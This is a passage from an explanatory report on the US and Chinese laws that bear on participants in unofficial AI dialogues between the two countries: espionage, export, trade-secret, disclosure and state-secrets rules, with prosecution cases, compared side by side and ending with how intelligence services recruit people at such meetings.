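Section 951 is also a risk for Chinese visitors. If a ministry has told a professor to find out how American labs test their models, he may be acting as its agent when he asks about this in San Francisco, even if the answers are public. The law exempts accredited diplomats and openly acknowledged representatives of a foreign government, but a professor who attends as a private scholar while following undisclosed instructions is neither.

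In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under these two laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Cases involving China have continued. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) told a hearing in June that Eileen Wang, the Californian mayor charged just before the May summit, had pleaded guilty to having acted as an illegal agent before she took office. According to the Justice Department, another American, Pauken, pleaded guilty after working for years at the direction of the MSS.

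A case involving South Korea is closer to a dialogue participant's situation. In 2024 prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst and think-tank expert on Korea, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, alleging that she had argued for South Korean positions in the media in return for luxury gifts. ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026) reported that, weeks before her trial was due to start, the Justice Department agreed to suspend the case for a year and then drop it if she stays out of legal trouble. Terry maintained her innocence, but under the deal she admitted accepting handbags and coats worth about $9,245 from South Korea's intelligence service. She also admitted sharing notes with one of its officers from an off-the-record meeting with Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State.

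Experts routinely compare notes after such meetings. Terry's notes were useful to prosecutors because of who received them and what that service had given her. An American who attends a private briefing in Washington and then a dialogue in Beijing should assume that sharing the briefing's contents at the dialogue could look like work for a foreign government.

### The Logan Act

Taken literally, the Logan Act of 1799 best fits a Track II dialogue. It bars American citizens acting without their government's authority from communicating with a foreign government or its officials to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A retired admiral who urges a Chinese official to accept limits on military AI comes close to that description, particularly in a Track 1.5 meeting, which officials attend.

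Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. A federal judge suggested in 1964 that its wording was too vague to be constitutional. Politicians mention the act more often than prosecutors do, usually to accuse an opponent of undermining the government's foreign policy. The realistic risk to a participant is therefore a hostile headline or a letter from Congress. Organizers can reduce that risk by telling the State Department about a meeting beforehand. This does not authorize participants to negotiate, but it makes it harder to accuse them of going behind the government's back.

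### An employer's secrets

Trade-secret law poses a greater risk to lab employees. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing one for commercial gain carries up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to 15 years if the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organization it controls, which could include a Chinese state university. Telling someone the secret without permission counts as theft, and a listener who knowingly receives a stolen secret can also be guilty.

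These rules apply even where the EAR do not require a licence. A lab employee could probably describe the unpublished safeguard method to the Chinese professor in Geneva without a licence, but the method is still the lab's secret, and describing it without permission probably breaks the employee's contract. The lab can dismiss the employee or sue without showing that anyone meant to help China.

Criminal cases need much stronger evidence. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was working with Chinese technology companies. An employee who accidentally reveals one detail while arguing about safety leaves no such record and probably lacks the intent the offence requires.

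### Clearance holders and the Tellis case

Participants with a security clearance have extra duties. Under a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, they must report unofficial foreign travel and normally get approval before they leave. They must also report contact with anyone they know or suspect works for a foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreign citizens that involve affection or personal obligation. They usually don't have to report a single conversation over coffee, but they may have to report a relationship with a Chinese delegate they meet every year and exchange family news and gifts with.

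Former officials who give up their clearance no longer have most of the reporting duties, but they must still protect classified information for life. If they apply again, they must answer questions on the form about foreign conferences and contacts with foreign governments over the previous seven years, so participants should keep a list of dates, places and names.

Investigators looked closely at contacts with Chinese officials in the case of Ashley Tellis, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who also advised the State Department and the Pentagon. Federal agents arrested him in October 2025, and prosecutors charged him with unlawfully retaining national defence information, according to the Justice Department's *Vienna Man Arrested, Charged with Unlawfully Retaining National Defense Information* (2025). The FBI's affidavit also described years of meetings with Chinese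 officials, including a 2023 dinner near Washington where they allegedly discussed AI, according to ClearanceJobs' *Former Pentagon Contractor Charged With Keeping Classified Documents at Home* (2025). The affidavit mentioned gift bags from his hosts and an envelope that he brought to one dinner and did not appear to take home.

Prosecutors never accused Tellis of giving anyone classified information. The later indictment concerned 11 documents kept at his home, some of them about China's nuclear capabilities, according to IANS's *Ashley Tellis indicted on 11 Espionage counts in US Court*. The defence argued that prosecutors had chosen the wrong part of the Espionage Act. That part covers people whose possession of the documents was unauthorized, but according to the indictment, the government had entrusted Tellis with them. On 16 April 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff dismissed the case without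 prejudice, as IANS's *Indian American expert Ashley Tellis espionage case dismissed by US judge* (2026) reported, so prosecutors may charge him again under another provision. They do not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

The dismissal did not settle whether Tellis mishandled documents, and no court found anything illegal in the dinners. But the dinners made his handling of the documents look more suspicious. Someone who improperly holds classified documents and also meets Chinese officials can expect investigators to connect the two, even if they are unrelated.

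### Personal data

A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts deals that give China, or people and companies closely tied to it, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The threshold depends on the type of data. It is more than 10,000 people within a year for health records and more than 100 for human genomes. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or has no names attached.

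A participant speaking from memory is unlikely to share enough data to reach those numbers. The risk arises if a dialogue leads to joint work. For example, an American company might license real medical conversations to a Chinese partner so that both can test how chatbots answer patients. The rule mainly covers commercial arrangements, including employment and supplier contracts, and exempts some federally funded research. It generally doesn't cover universities that exchange data without payment, but privacy law or the terms of a grant may still forbid the exchange.

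### What federally funded scientists have to disclose

University scientists mostly deal with research security through disclosure forms. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, directed federal agencies to standardize what grant applicants disclose. Applicants now list all their academic and professional appointments, including unpaid and honorary ones, and all support for their research, whether money, equipment or staff. NSPM-33 also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a research-security programme, which covers foreign travel.

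The forms do not require applicants to list every Chinese scientist they have met. The table gives the usual rules for federally funded scientists and for people with a clearance, though individual agencies and universities can ask for more.

| Contact | Federally funded scientist | Clearance holder |
|---|---|---|
| One discussion at a dialogue | No disclosure | Report if the other person may work for an intelligence service |
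| A lasting friendship with a delegate | No disclosure unless it brings research support | Report if it involves affection or obligation |
| A trip paid for by a Chinese host | Often report to the university; report to the funder if the trip includes research | Report the trip, whoever pays |
| An honorary post at a Chinese university | Disclose, even if unpaid | Usually report |
| A joint project with Chinese staff or equipment | Disclose | Report if it creates a continuing personal or financial tie |

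Paid trips cause the most confusion. Researchers generally do not have to list conference travel on grant forms, but those with funding from the National Institutes of Health may have to tell their university about travel that a foreign institution paid for. Reporting a trip unnecessarily takes only a few minutes, so there is little reason to guess.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars people in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from working on federally funded research projects. These programs offer pay, titles or free travel in return for something improper, such as handing over intellectual property or hiding the arrangement from an American employer. The sponsor must be a country of concern, such as China, or an institution on certain US lists. Congress said the policy should not stop scientists from giving academic talks or joining open, reciprocal international exchanges,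 unless a listed institution funds, organizes or manages the event. Participants therefore need to know who is funding and running an event they are invited to. A free flight to a dialogue is not a talent program, but if the host later offers a visiting professorship that requires the guest to recruit students or keep the post secret, the guest should refuse.

The Pentagon has a stricter rule for its own grants. It cannot fund a fundamental research project if a researcher on the project receives support from an institution on its "1286 list" of foreign institutions it considers a security risk. Congress continued the restriction in the 2026 defence act, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

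Universities must also tell the Education Department about foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year, and the National Science Foundation collects reports on smaller sums from China and other countries of concern. A Chinese sponsor's contribution to a university-run dialogue could be reportable. Members of Congress have tried to expand the Education Department's reporting system by attaching the proposed DETERRENT Act to the 2027 defence bill, according to *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward* by NAICU, which represents private non-profit colleges.

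### Texas and Florida

Staff at public universities may also face state rules. In November 2024 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state employees, including those at public universities, from travelling to China for work. They must tell their employer about personal trips there and attend briefings before and after. A University of Texas professor therefore cannot attend a Beijing dialogue as part of the job, but can meet the same people in Geneva. The ban does not cover staff at private universities such as Rice University.

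A 2021 Florida law requires large public research universities to screen and approve their researchers' work-related foreign travel. A 2023 law requires state universities to get approval from the state's university authorities before making agreements with institutions in China and six other countries. A Florida professor can attend a dialogue as an individual after getting travel approval, but a Florida university that wants to host one jointly with Tsinghua would probably need state approval for the partnership.

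### Why missing paperwork led to prosecutions

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. In many of its academic cases, prosecutors accused professors of hiding Chinese posts or funding from their universities and federal agencies, without alleging spying. Meeting a Chinese scientist is legal, but knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and so is obtaining a grant by deception. Prosecutors can compare a signed grant application with a Chinese contract, whereas to prove espionage they would have to show that the professor passed on a protected secret.

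*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) identified 77 China Initiative cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction figure makes the initiative look weaker than it was, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts.

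The academic cases had mixed results. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying about his role in China's Thousand Talents programme, and he served two days in jail and six months of house arrest. Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State, pleaded guilty to lying on applications for National Institutes of Health grants and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. The first trial of Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, ended without a verdict, and a judge then acquitted him. A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts. The trial judge threw out three, and in 2024 an appeals court overturned the last because his omission could not have affected any federal funding decision.

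#### Gang Chen

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and a naturalized American born in China, faced criminal charges for a year in a case that probably should never have started. Border officers took his devices when he returned from China in January 2020, and agents arrested him a year later. Prosecutors said he had hidden Chinese appointments from the Department of Energy, which funded his research, and charged him with fraud and with failing to declare a Chinese bank account.

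The complaint quoted a 2016 email from Chen to himself that began "promote chinese collaboration". Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Boston, said that the allegations suggested "loyalty to China" as well as greed. Much of the Chinese money that prosecutors described had gone to MIT under its agreement with a university in Shenzhen.

In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all the charges. Energy Department officials had told them that the department did not require Chen to disclose the posts when he applied and that it would have funded him anyway. This is only partly reassuring for scientists today, because forms have become more explicit and an applicant who leaves out a Chinese appointment can no longer easily claim that the form didn't ask about it. The private email also shows a risk of taking notes at a dialogue, since a line that records what a Chinese delegate wants can look like the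 note-taker's own plan.

### Scrutiny or profiling?

Republicans on the House Select Committee on China, the main congressional investigators in this field, think the existing rules are too weak. In a September 2025 report, they counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than half involved organizations tied to China's defence research. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said such work turned American universities into "a pipeline for the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions" (Zhang, 2025, *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties*).

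The committee's point about institutions is reasonable. A professor usually can't tell what a Chinese co-author's laboratory does for the military, and the co-author may not be free to say. Disclosure doesn't help if nobody acts on it. But a count of papers does not show how much the collaboration helped the Chinese military, especially since the results were public. It is also weak evidence about policy dialogues, where participants don't run experiments together.

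Moolenaar's first remedy, the SAFE Research Act, would have covered some dialogues. It would have denied federal research money to scientists who had ties to a "hostile foreign entity" or had ended such ties within the past five years. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of travel to China. Conference participation could have counted as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). The House passed the measure as part of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025.

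In May 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill. Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) that it would turn the administration's existing research-security actions into law. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), would stop scientists from using federal awards to collaborate on research with organizations on about a dozen government lists, or with people associated with those organizations. Collaboration includes writing a paper together and sharing data. The ban would not cover a privately funded dialogue, but an American could not use a federal grant to write a safety paper with someone from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because the academy is on the Entity List.

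Moolenaar also filed the measure as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, and it is unclear whether the measure will become law. According to the AAU, the Senate's version of the bill has a different proposal, which would make the Pentagon's research-security programme permanent and require universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to appoint a chief research security officer.

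University associations told Congress that the SAFE Research Act had "enormously broad definitions" and that the existing disclosure rules were working. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, reported in *Victory for American Research* (2025) that more than 750 scholars signed a letter against the act. The forum argued that vague rules make biased enforcement against scientists of Chinese descent more likely.

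The 90% figure from the China Initiative does not prove bias by itself, because cases about ties to China tend to involve people with family or professional links there. When the Justice Department closed the initiative, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no evidence of racial bias in its decisions, but accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had contributed to a perception of bias. Conviction rates are a better test of bias. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Andrew Kim, 2018) examined economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2015. About one in five defendants with Chinese names were never convicted of spying or another serious offence, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Kim inferred ethnicity from names and the numbers were small, but the pattern suggests that prosecutors charged Chinese Americans on weaker evidence.

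The effect on scientists' behaviour is easier to document. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (PNAS, 2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. The paper also found that departures of such scientists from the United States rose sharply after the initiative began.

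The survey probably overstates the average level of fear, because worried people had more reason to answer and the Asian American Scholar Forum helped to run it. It also took place as the initiative was ending. The pandemic and hostility towards Asian Americans may explain some of the departures. Even if the true figures were half as high, they would matter to dialogue organizers, because Chinese-born scientists in the United States are often able to follow both sides of a technical conversation, and those with federal grants have a good reason to decline an invitation.

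## What does Chinese law forbid people to say, collect or send?

US export controls mainly restrict the person who supplies information, but under Chinese law, asking for sensitive information can be the same offence as supplying it. Chinese secrecy and espionage laws also apply a looser test. US export rules mostly depend on whether information is on a control list and whether it is public, while the Chinese laws depend on whether it bears on national security or interests, which officials may not decide until after the conversation.

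None of these laws forbids Chinese experts to meet foreigners. Published research and general policy views are normally safe to discuss. Unpublished facts about Chinese institutions are riskier, and they are often what foreign delegates most want to hear.

### What counts as espionage

The official translation of China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), lists six kinds of espionage. Some involve a foreign spy agency or its agents, for example accepting a task from one, but Article 4(3) doesn't require a spy agency. Under it, a foreign institution or individual commits espionage by stealing, "spying out", or illegally buying or supplying state secrets, intelligence, or any other "document, data, material or article" that bears on the country's security or interests. A foreign university or think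 tank could count as such an institution. The clause also covers Chinese people who collude with such an institution or act with its money.

The previous version of this clause covered only state secrets and intelligence. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) pointed out that the revision does not define the new category. NCSC (2023), the US government's counter-intelligence centre, warned that Chinese authorities could consider any document or data relevant to national security, and it named academics and researchers among those at risk. That warning comes from a rival service and does not address which acts the clause forbids. Reading a public report is not stealing it or illegally buying it. The risk lies in the ban on "spying out" (刺探), which Faegre Drinker translates as "pry into", because the law does not define when asking becomes prying.

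Chinese citizens who discover espionage must report it, and people questioned by investigators must answer truthfully. A Chinese delegate therefore cannot rely on the Chatham House Rule to avoid telling the Ministry of State Security (MSS) about the meeting.

The Counter-Espionage Law is mainly an administrative law. The MSS can use it to impose up to 15 days' detention and a fine for conduct that is not a crime. Prosecutors need the Criminal Law to send someone to prison.

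### The criminal offences

Articles 110 and 111 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily translation, 2020) matter most. Article 110 punishes people who join an espionage organization or accept a mission from it, normally with ten years to life in prison. Article 111, which is more relevant to a dialogue, punishes anyone who steals, spies on, or illegally buys or provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organization or individual. The usual sentence is five to ten years, with less for minor cases and up to life for especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm is extremely serious.

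The Supreme People's Court defines "intelligence" as matters that involve the nation's security and interests and that are not public or, under regulations, should not become public. The definition comes from an interpretation in force since January 2001, which the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* partly translates. A Chinese professor who tells an American about a ministry's unpublished tests of a domestic model might therefore be supplying intelligence, even if nobody classified the results. The court treats supplying a single item as a minor case, punishable by up to five years in prison, unless it does serious harm.

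People could already go to prison for passing on unclassified information before the 2023 revision, so it changed less than the publicity suggested. The revision gave the MSS wider grounds to investigate and impose administrative penalties, including over material that might not meet the criminal definition of intelligence because it is already public.

### State secrets and work secrets

A state secret is a matter with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified through legal procedures and may disclose only to a limited group for a limited time. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force since May 2024, lists the subjects that can qualify, including major policy decisions, diplomacy, economic development, and science and technology. The secrecy administration can add others. The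 law classifies state secrets as top secret, secret or confidential.

An AI dialogue touches several of these subjects. A Chinese adviser who describes Beijing's negotiating position before the next round of official talks could disclose a diplomatic secret without mentioning any technology. An American official doing the same might also disclose classified information. But American classification rules do not cover an ordinary university's unclassified research, whereas Chinese state universities can hold and produce state secrets through their work for ministries.

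The 2024 revision also added work secrets to the State Secrets Law. Article 64 requires government agencies and related bodies to protect this unclassified but sensitive information, and leaves the details to separate measures. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* noted that the category has no clear definition.

*Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (Geotechnopolit, 2024) argued that foreigners had misread Article 64, which places duties on agencies and their staff. Civil servants have had to protect work secrets since 2005, and the United States has a similar category, "controlled unclassified information". This reading of Article 64 is persuasive, and it means that work secrets pose a greater risk to a professor who sits on a ministry's advisory committee than to a visitor. The visitor still faces some risk,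 because a leaked work secret could also count as intelligence or as a document related to national interests.

The revised law also provides for monitoring data that becomes secret when aggregated, according to Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024). Wei's *China warns propaganda staff and classified units to stop media leaks* reports that an account linked to the secrecy administration cautioned staff that foreign forces often scrutinize public information. A researcher who assembles hundreds of public procurement notices into a map of China's AI data centres may therefore hold something more sensitive than any single notice.

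### Secret after the fact

Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation, a person can be guilty of supplying a state secret even if the item has no secrecy stamp, provided they know or should know that it concerns national security and interests. If the item's status is in doubt, the national or provincial secrecy authority decides. The Counter-Espionage Law provides for the same assessment once a possible crime is under investigation, so a participant may learn how officials classify a document only after becoming a suspect.

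Dui Hua, an American group that follows the cases of Chinese prisoners, has described two cases involving state secrets. Xue Feng, an American geologist, bought an oil-industry database for his employer, a US consultancy. The database gave the coordinates of more than 30,000 wells, and the authorities treated all of them as confidential, although about 2,000 of the wells were outside China or already widely known. In 2010 a court sentenced him to eight years in prison. The historian Xu Zerong received 13 years for sending a South Korean scholar photocopies of books from the 1950s about the Korean War. Officials still considered the books top secret, even though the 30-year legal limit on that classification had passed.

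The journalist Gao Yu received a five-year prison sentence for giving a Communist Party document that warned against Western values to a Chinese-language media company in the United States. According to the legal scholar He Bing, official media had reported the document's main points months before the text appeared online.

Dui Hua chose these cases because they were troubling, so they do not show how often such prosecutions happen. The authorities also had other reasons to punish Gao, who was a critic. The cases of Xue and Xu are harder to dismiss, because Xue was a consultant buying industry data and Xu was a historian copying old books, which are both fairly ordinary work.

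### Data that leaves China

Three laws govern data: the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. State Council regulations in force since January 2025 supplement them, according to Clifford Chance's *China Finally Has Its State Council Level Legislation for Data Security* (2024).

The Data Security Law restricts the export of "important" data and protects "national core" data more strictly. It largely leaves regulators to decide which data belong in these categories, as Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues noted in a study of Chinese export controls for a network funded by the Dutch foreign ministry. They described the law as in effect "an export control for data". The law also applies to people who handle data abroad in ways that harm China's national security.

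In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China made the rules easier to follow by saying that organizations need not treat data as important for export purposes unless a regulator has told them it is or has published a notice saying so. Most organizations can also send ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. Sending sensitive personal data, such as health records, normally requires a standard contract or certificate even for a small transfer, and requires the security assessment if the transfer covers 10,000 people or more.

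Chinese rules are looser than US rules in one respect, because the Personal Information Protection Law doesn't cover information that nobody can trace back to a person, while the US Justice Department's rule on bulk data covers even records without names.

### Technology that leaves in conversation

The Export Control Law of 2020 is the closest Chinese counterpart to the EAR. It covers controlled goods, technology and services that are transferred out of China or that Chinese citizens and organizations supply to foreigners. A Chinese engineer who explains a controlled technique to an American visitor in Shanghai may therefore need a licence, much as under the American deemed-export rule. The American rule depends on the listener's nationality, whereas the Chinese law depends on both people's nationalities when they talk inside China.

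Of China's several lists of controlled items, the most relevant to AI is the catalogue that the commerce and science ministries publish jointly. Exporting its prohibited technologies is illegal, and exporting its restricted technologies requires a licence, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The catalogue covers far more than weapons and computers, as the full translation by Georgetown University's CSET shows (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). For example, it prohibits exporting techniques for making traditional calligraphy paper. It also prohibits exporting information-security technologies that involve state secrets and that Chinese government, financial, industrial or research bodies use, including methods of detecting threats. An engineer who explained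 how a state laboratory protects its models from intruders could come close to what that entry prohibits.

Beijing added AI entries to the restricted list in 2020, when the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok. The entries include AI interfaces, speech synthesis and systems that use people's data to recommend content to them, according to Qiao-Franco and colleagues. These are mostly components of consumer apps, and the entries do not obviously cover ways of testing a large language model for dangerous behaviour. That may change, because the Chinese government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. Chinese participants need to check the current text before each meeting.

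The catalogue's general principles do not exempt published information or fundamental research. Chinese regulators do sometimes include such an exemption, as they did for technology in the public domain and basic scientific research in an October 2025 notice on rare-earth technology. A delegate cannot assume that the same exemption applies to AI.

Newer rules treat teaching as a form of technology transfer. Regulations on outbound investment that took effect in July 2026 bar Chinese investors from transferring prohibited technology abroad by "providing technical guidance across borders" or arranging training, The Jerusalem Post reported. The regulations came shortly after Beijing ordered the unwinding of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, according to GMT8 Press' *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line*. The regulations apply to investors, so they don't cover a professor's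 seminar, but they may cover a start-up founder who discusses a joint venture over dinner at a dialogue. Chinese citizens who break technology-export rules can also face an exit ban under a State Council order that Song and Guan analysed.

### The April 2026 supply-chain regulations

The State Council published its regulations on industrial and supply-chain security on 7 April 2026, and they took effect at once. Article 13 forbids anyone to conduct supply-chain investigations or collect supply-chain information in China "in violation of relevant state provisions", but does not define these activities. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) advised companies to assume that any structured collection of data about a Chinese partner's supply chain, such as mapping "critical nodes, capacities, or substitution plans", could attract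 scrutiny.

CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* interprets the article more narrowly. It argues that the article creates no new prohibition and only links supply-chain research to existing laws on national security, data and espionage. The wording supports CMS, since a person has to break some other rule first. But those other rules are vague, so Morgan Lewis's advice is sensible for anyone studying where Chinese labs get their chips.

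The regulations could also affect whom organizers exclude. Article 15 lets the authorities investigate foreigners who cut off normal transactions with Chinese partners or discriminate against them, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. Penalties can include a ban on entering the country. CMS lists the exclusion of Chinese institutions from academic venues among the pressures the regulations address, which recalls the boycott of NeurIPS a few weeks earlier. Withdrawing one invitation to a dialogue would hardly cause substantial harm to a supply chain, but a large conference that barred every researcher from a major Chinese company would be at greater risk, even if its organizers believed American law required this.

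Chinese participants also have to check who is inviting them. In August 2026, people and organizations in China were under orders not to cooperate with listed foreign bodies, including an NGO, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. A Chinese professor could break such an order by joining one of the NGO's projects.

### Five ordinary acts at a dialogue in Beijing

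Suppose an American delegate asks a Chinese researcher how many advanced chips her laboratory has. If the laboratory has published the number, she can repeat it. If it hasn't, she bears most of the risk in answering, because she would be giving a foreigner unpublished information about a strategic resource. One question is unlikely to get the American into trouble. He is more exposed if he asks several delegates, writes down their answers and asks which suppliers the chips came from. American officials could use those answers to enforce US chip controls, so the MSS would have a plausible reason for concern. He could instead ask how a shortage of computing power affects safety testing in general.

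The speaker is responsible for showing a slide that contains a secret, but a foreigner who photographs it may be responsible for holding a copy. Written notes can create the same risk. According to Dui Hua, the journalist Shi Tao was sentenced to ten years in prison after sending a website in New York an account of a propaganda memo he had heard discussed at a staff meeting. Prosecutors emphasized that he had taken detailed notes although he knew that recording was forbidden. Chinese law also protects company secrets. *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect* (Cheng, 2026) reports that new rules in June 2026 explicitly extended this protection to data and algorithms. According to The National Law Review, the measures described in the rules include binding visitors to confidentiality and restricting entry to laboratories. Participants should photograph slides only with the speaker's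 permission, and take photographs on laboratory tours only with the host's.

Sharing a dataset of AI incidents mainly endangers the Chinese company that sends it. The records may contain users' conversations, which may include health details, and may describe security flaws. Since 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden people to give foreign organizations other than a network product's supplier details of undisclosed flaws in that product. It is unclear whether a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards counts as such a flaw. The foreign recipient is safer if the company confirms in writing that it has the necessary approvals. Both sides would avoid most of these problems by exchanging counts and general descriptions of incidents instead of raw records.

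When a foreign organizer surveys Chinese experts, the organizer faces the most legal risk, because the law regulates the collection itself. 2004 rules from the National Bureau of Statistics bar foreign organizations from conducting social or market surveys in China directly. They must use a licensed Chinese agency, and social surveys also need official approval. An informal show of hands probably doesn't count as a survey under these rules, but a questionnaire sent to 200 engineers probably does. The experts also take a risk if they disclose unpublished facts about their employers. It is safer to ask for their opinions, for example on when developers should stop training a model.

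Taking home a colleague's draft paper carries legal risk in China, though it may look like the most innocent of the five. Under the EAR, a draft intended for publication counts as published when the author sends it to a co-author. Chinese secrecy law has no comparable rule, and its definition of intelligence expressly covers material that is not yet public. The author bears most of the risk, particularly if the research was for a ministry or the military, but a visitor who asked for the draft repeatedly or paid for it could also be at risk. Chinese institutes commonly check papers for secrets before publication, so the simplest precaution is to wait until the author's institute has cleared the draft.

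Holding a dialogue in Geneva protects a foreign listener more than a Chinese speaker. Chinese criminal law applies to Chinese citizens abroad, and the speaker has to go home afterwards. Chinese authorities largely cannot reach the listener until the listener's next trip to China. Hong Kong offers less protection than it once did because it expanded its own state-secrets law in 2024, as Winston & Strawn explained.

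### How the two legal systems compare

Both governments can treat an explanation as an export, apply their rules outside their own territory and punish people who pass secrets to foreigners. The table compares the points that matter most to participants.

| Point of law | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for asking | Limited, for example if the person solicits an export violation | Possible for "spying out" secrets or intelligence |
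| Published information | Outside the EAR | No general exclusion in secrecy or espionage law |
| Unpublished academic research | Usually outside the EAR if the researcher is free to publish it | Depends on its subject and the institution's clearance |
| Status of an unmarked document | Courts can examine whether the law protected it | Secrecy authorities decide, sometimes during the investigation |
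| Refusal of an export licence | Appeal within the Commerce Department | Review within the government, with a final decision |

Chinese and US export licensing are more alike than their reputations suggest. In both countries, applicants challenge a decision mainly by asking the government to reconsider it. In the US, this is because the law behind the EAR excludes most ordinary court review. Both countries also let exporters ask officials for advice beforehand. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that the US government, too, can impose a sweeping restriction overnight through a private letter.

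The two countries differ more clearly in criminal cases. American judges dismissed the charges against Ashley Tellis and overturned Feng Tao's convictions, and the government had to accept those decisions or appeal. Defendants in China can appeal, but the secrecy authorities determine whether the material was secret, and courts hear secrecy cases in private. Qiao-Franco and colleagues note that judges do not ultimately decide strategic questions involving powerful foreign partners. They describe compliance with China's broadly worded export controls as a continuing dialogue with the authorities. A visiting professor usually can't maintain that dialogue the way a company with a legal department in Beijing can.

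### Beijing's reasons and the record of enforcement

Chinese officials present these laws as a response to foreign pressure and new technology. The secrecy administration said digital technology had made state secrets harder to manage, according to China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024). The commerce ministry says its export catalogue protects national security and development while promoting international cooperation. These reasons are plausible, since American agencies collect intelligence on Chinese AI and the United States restricted chip exports to China before Beijing built much of its own system.

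The 2024 secrecy law also requires officials to follow principles of "necessity and rationality" when they set the scope of state secrets, and to review existing secrets every year. Geotechnopolit took these limits as evidence that Beijing wanted more precise classification and that foreigners had exaggerated the danger. But the limits mostly govern officials, and they do not give a suspect an obvious way to prove in court that an official classified too much.

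Law firms that advise foreign companies have emphasized different points about the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law. Winston & Strawn regarded most of the changes as modernization that would not significantly alter how businesses deal with the law. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) stressed that the law remains ambiguous, which leaves the government discretion over whom to prosecute. These views are compatible, since the old law was ambiguous too.

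There is too little public information about enforcement to show how officials use that discretion. Dui Hua estimates that prosecutors have indicted more than 1,000 people a year for endangering state security since 2015, but China has never published a breakdown by offence. The total includes subversion and separatism, and outsiders cannot tell how many cases began with a conversation with a foreigner. Qiao-Franco and colleagues found that accounts of cases against researchers accused of sending information abroad give little or no detail about the arguments or the court's reasoning.

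Some evidence also suggests that the state wants research contacts to continue. Qiao-Franco and colleagues cite a survey of 65 researchers involved in Europe–China collaborations, 69% of whom thought the Chinese government encouraged such work across many or all academic fields. The sample was small, included only people who were already collaborating, and did not concern the United States. Still, the result is consistent with how China's laws are written, since they let officials welcome a meeting and later investigate it.

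## How do intelligence services use meetings like these?

Intelligence services want to know what the other side's experts think and who listens to them, and they can learn both from an unofficial dialogue. A service can read a delegate's trip report or ask a colleague what the visitors seemed worried about, without having a spy in the room. It may also look for a participant who could later supply secrets. That is probably much less common, but a participant has far more to lose from being recruited.

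### From a first meeting to a secret

Recruiters usually work in stages. They first spot someone with useful knowledge, perhaps in a conference programme, and then assess what the person has access to and what they want, such as money or recognition. An officer or a helper befriends the person through meals, praise and invitations, and draws out information in conversation. The recruiter then offers a small paid task, such as writing a short paper on a public subject, and gradually moves on to asking for secrets.

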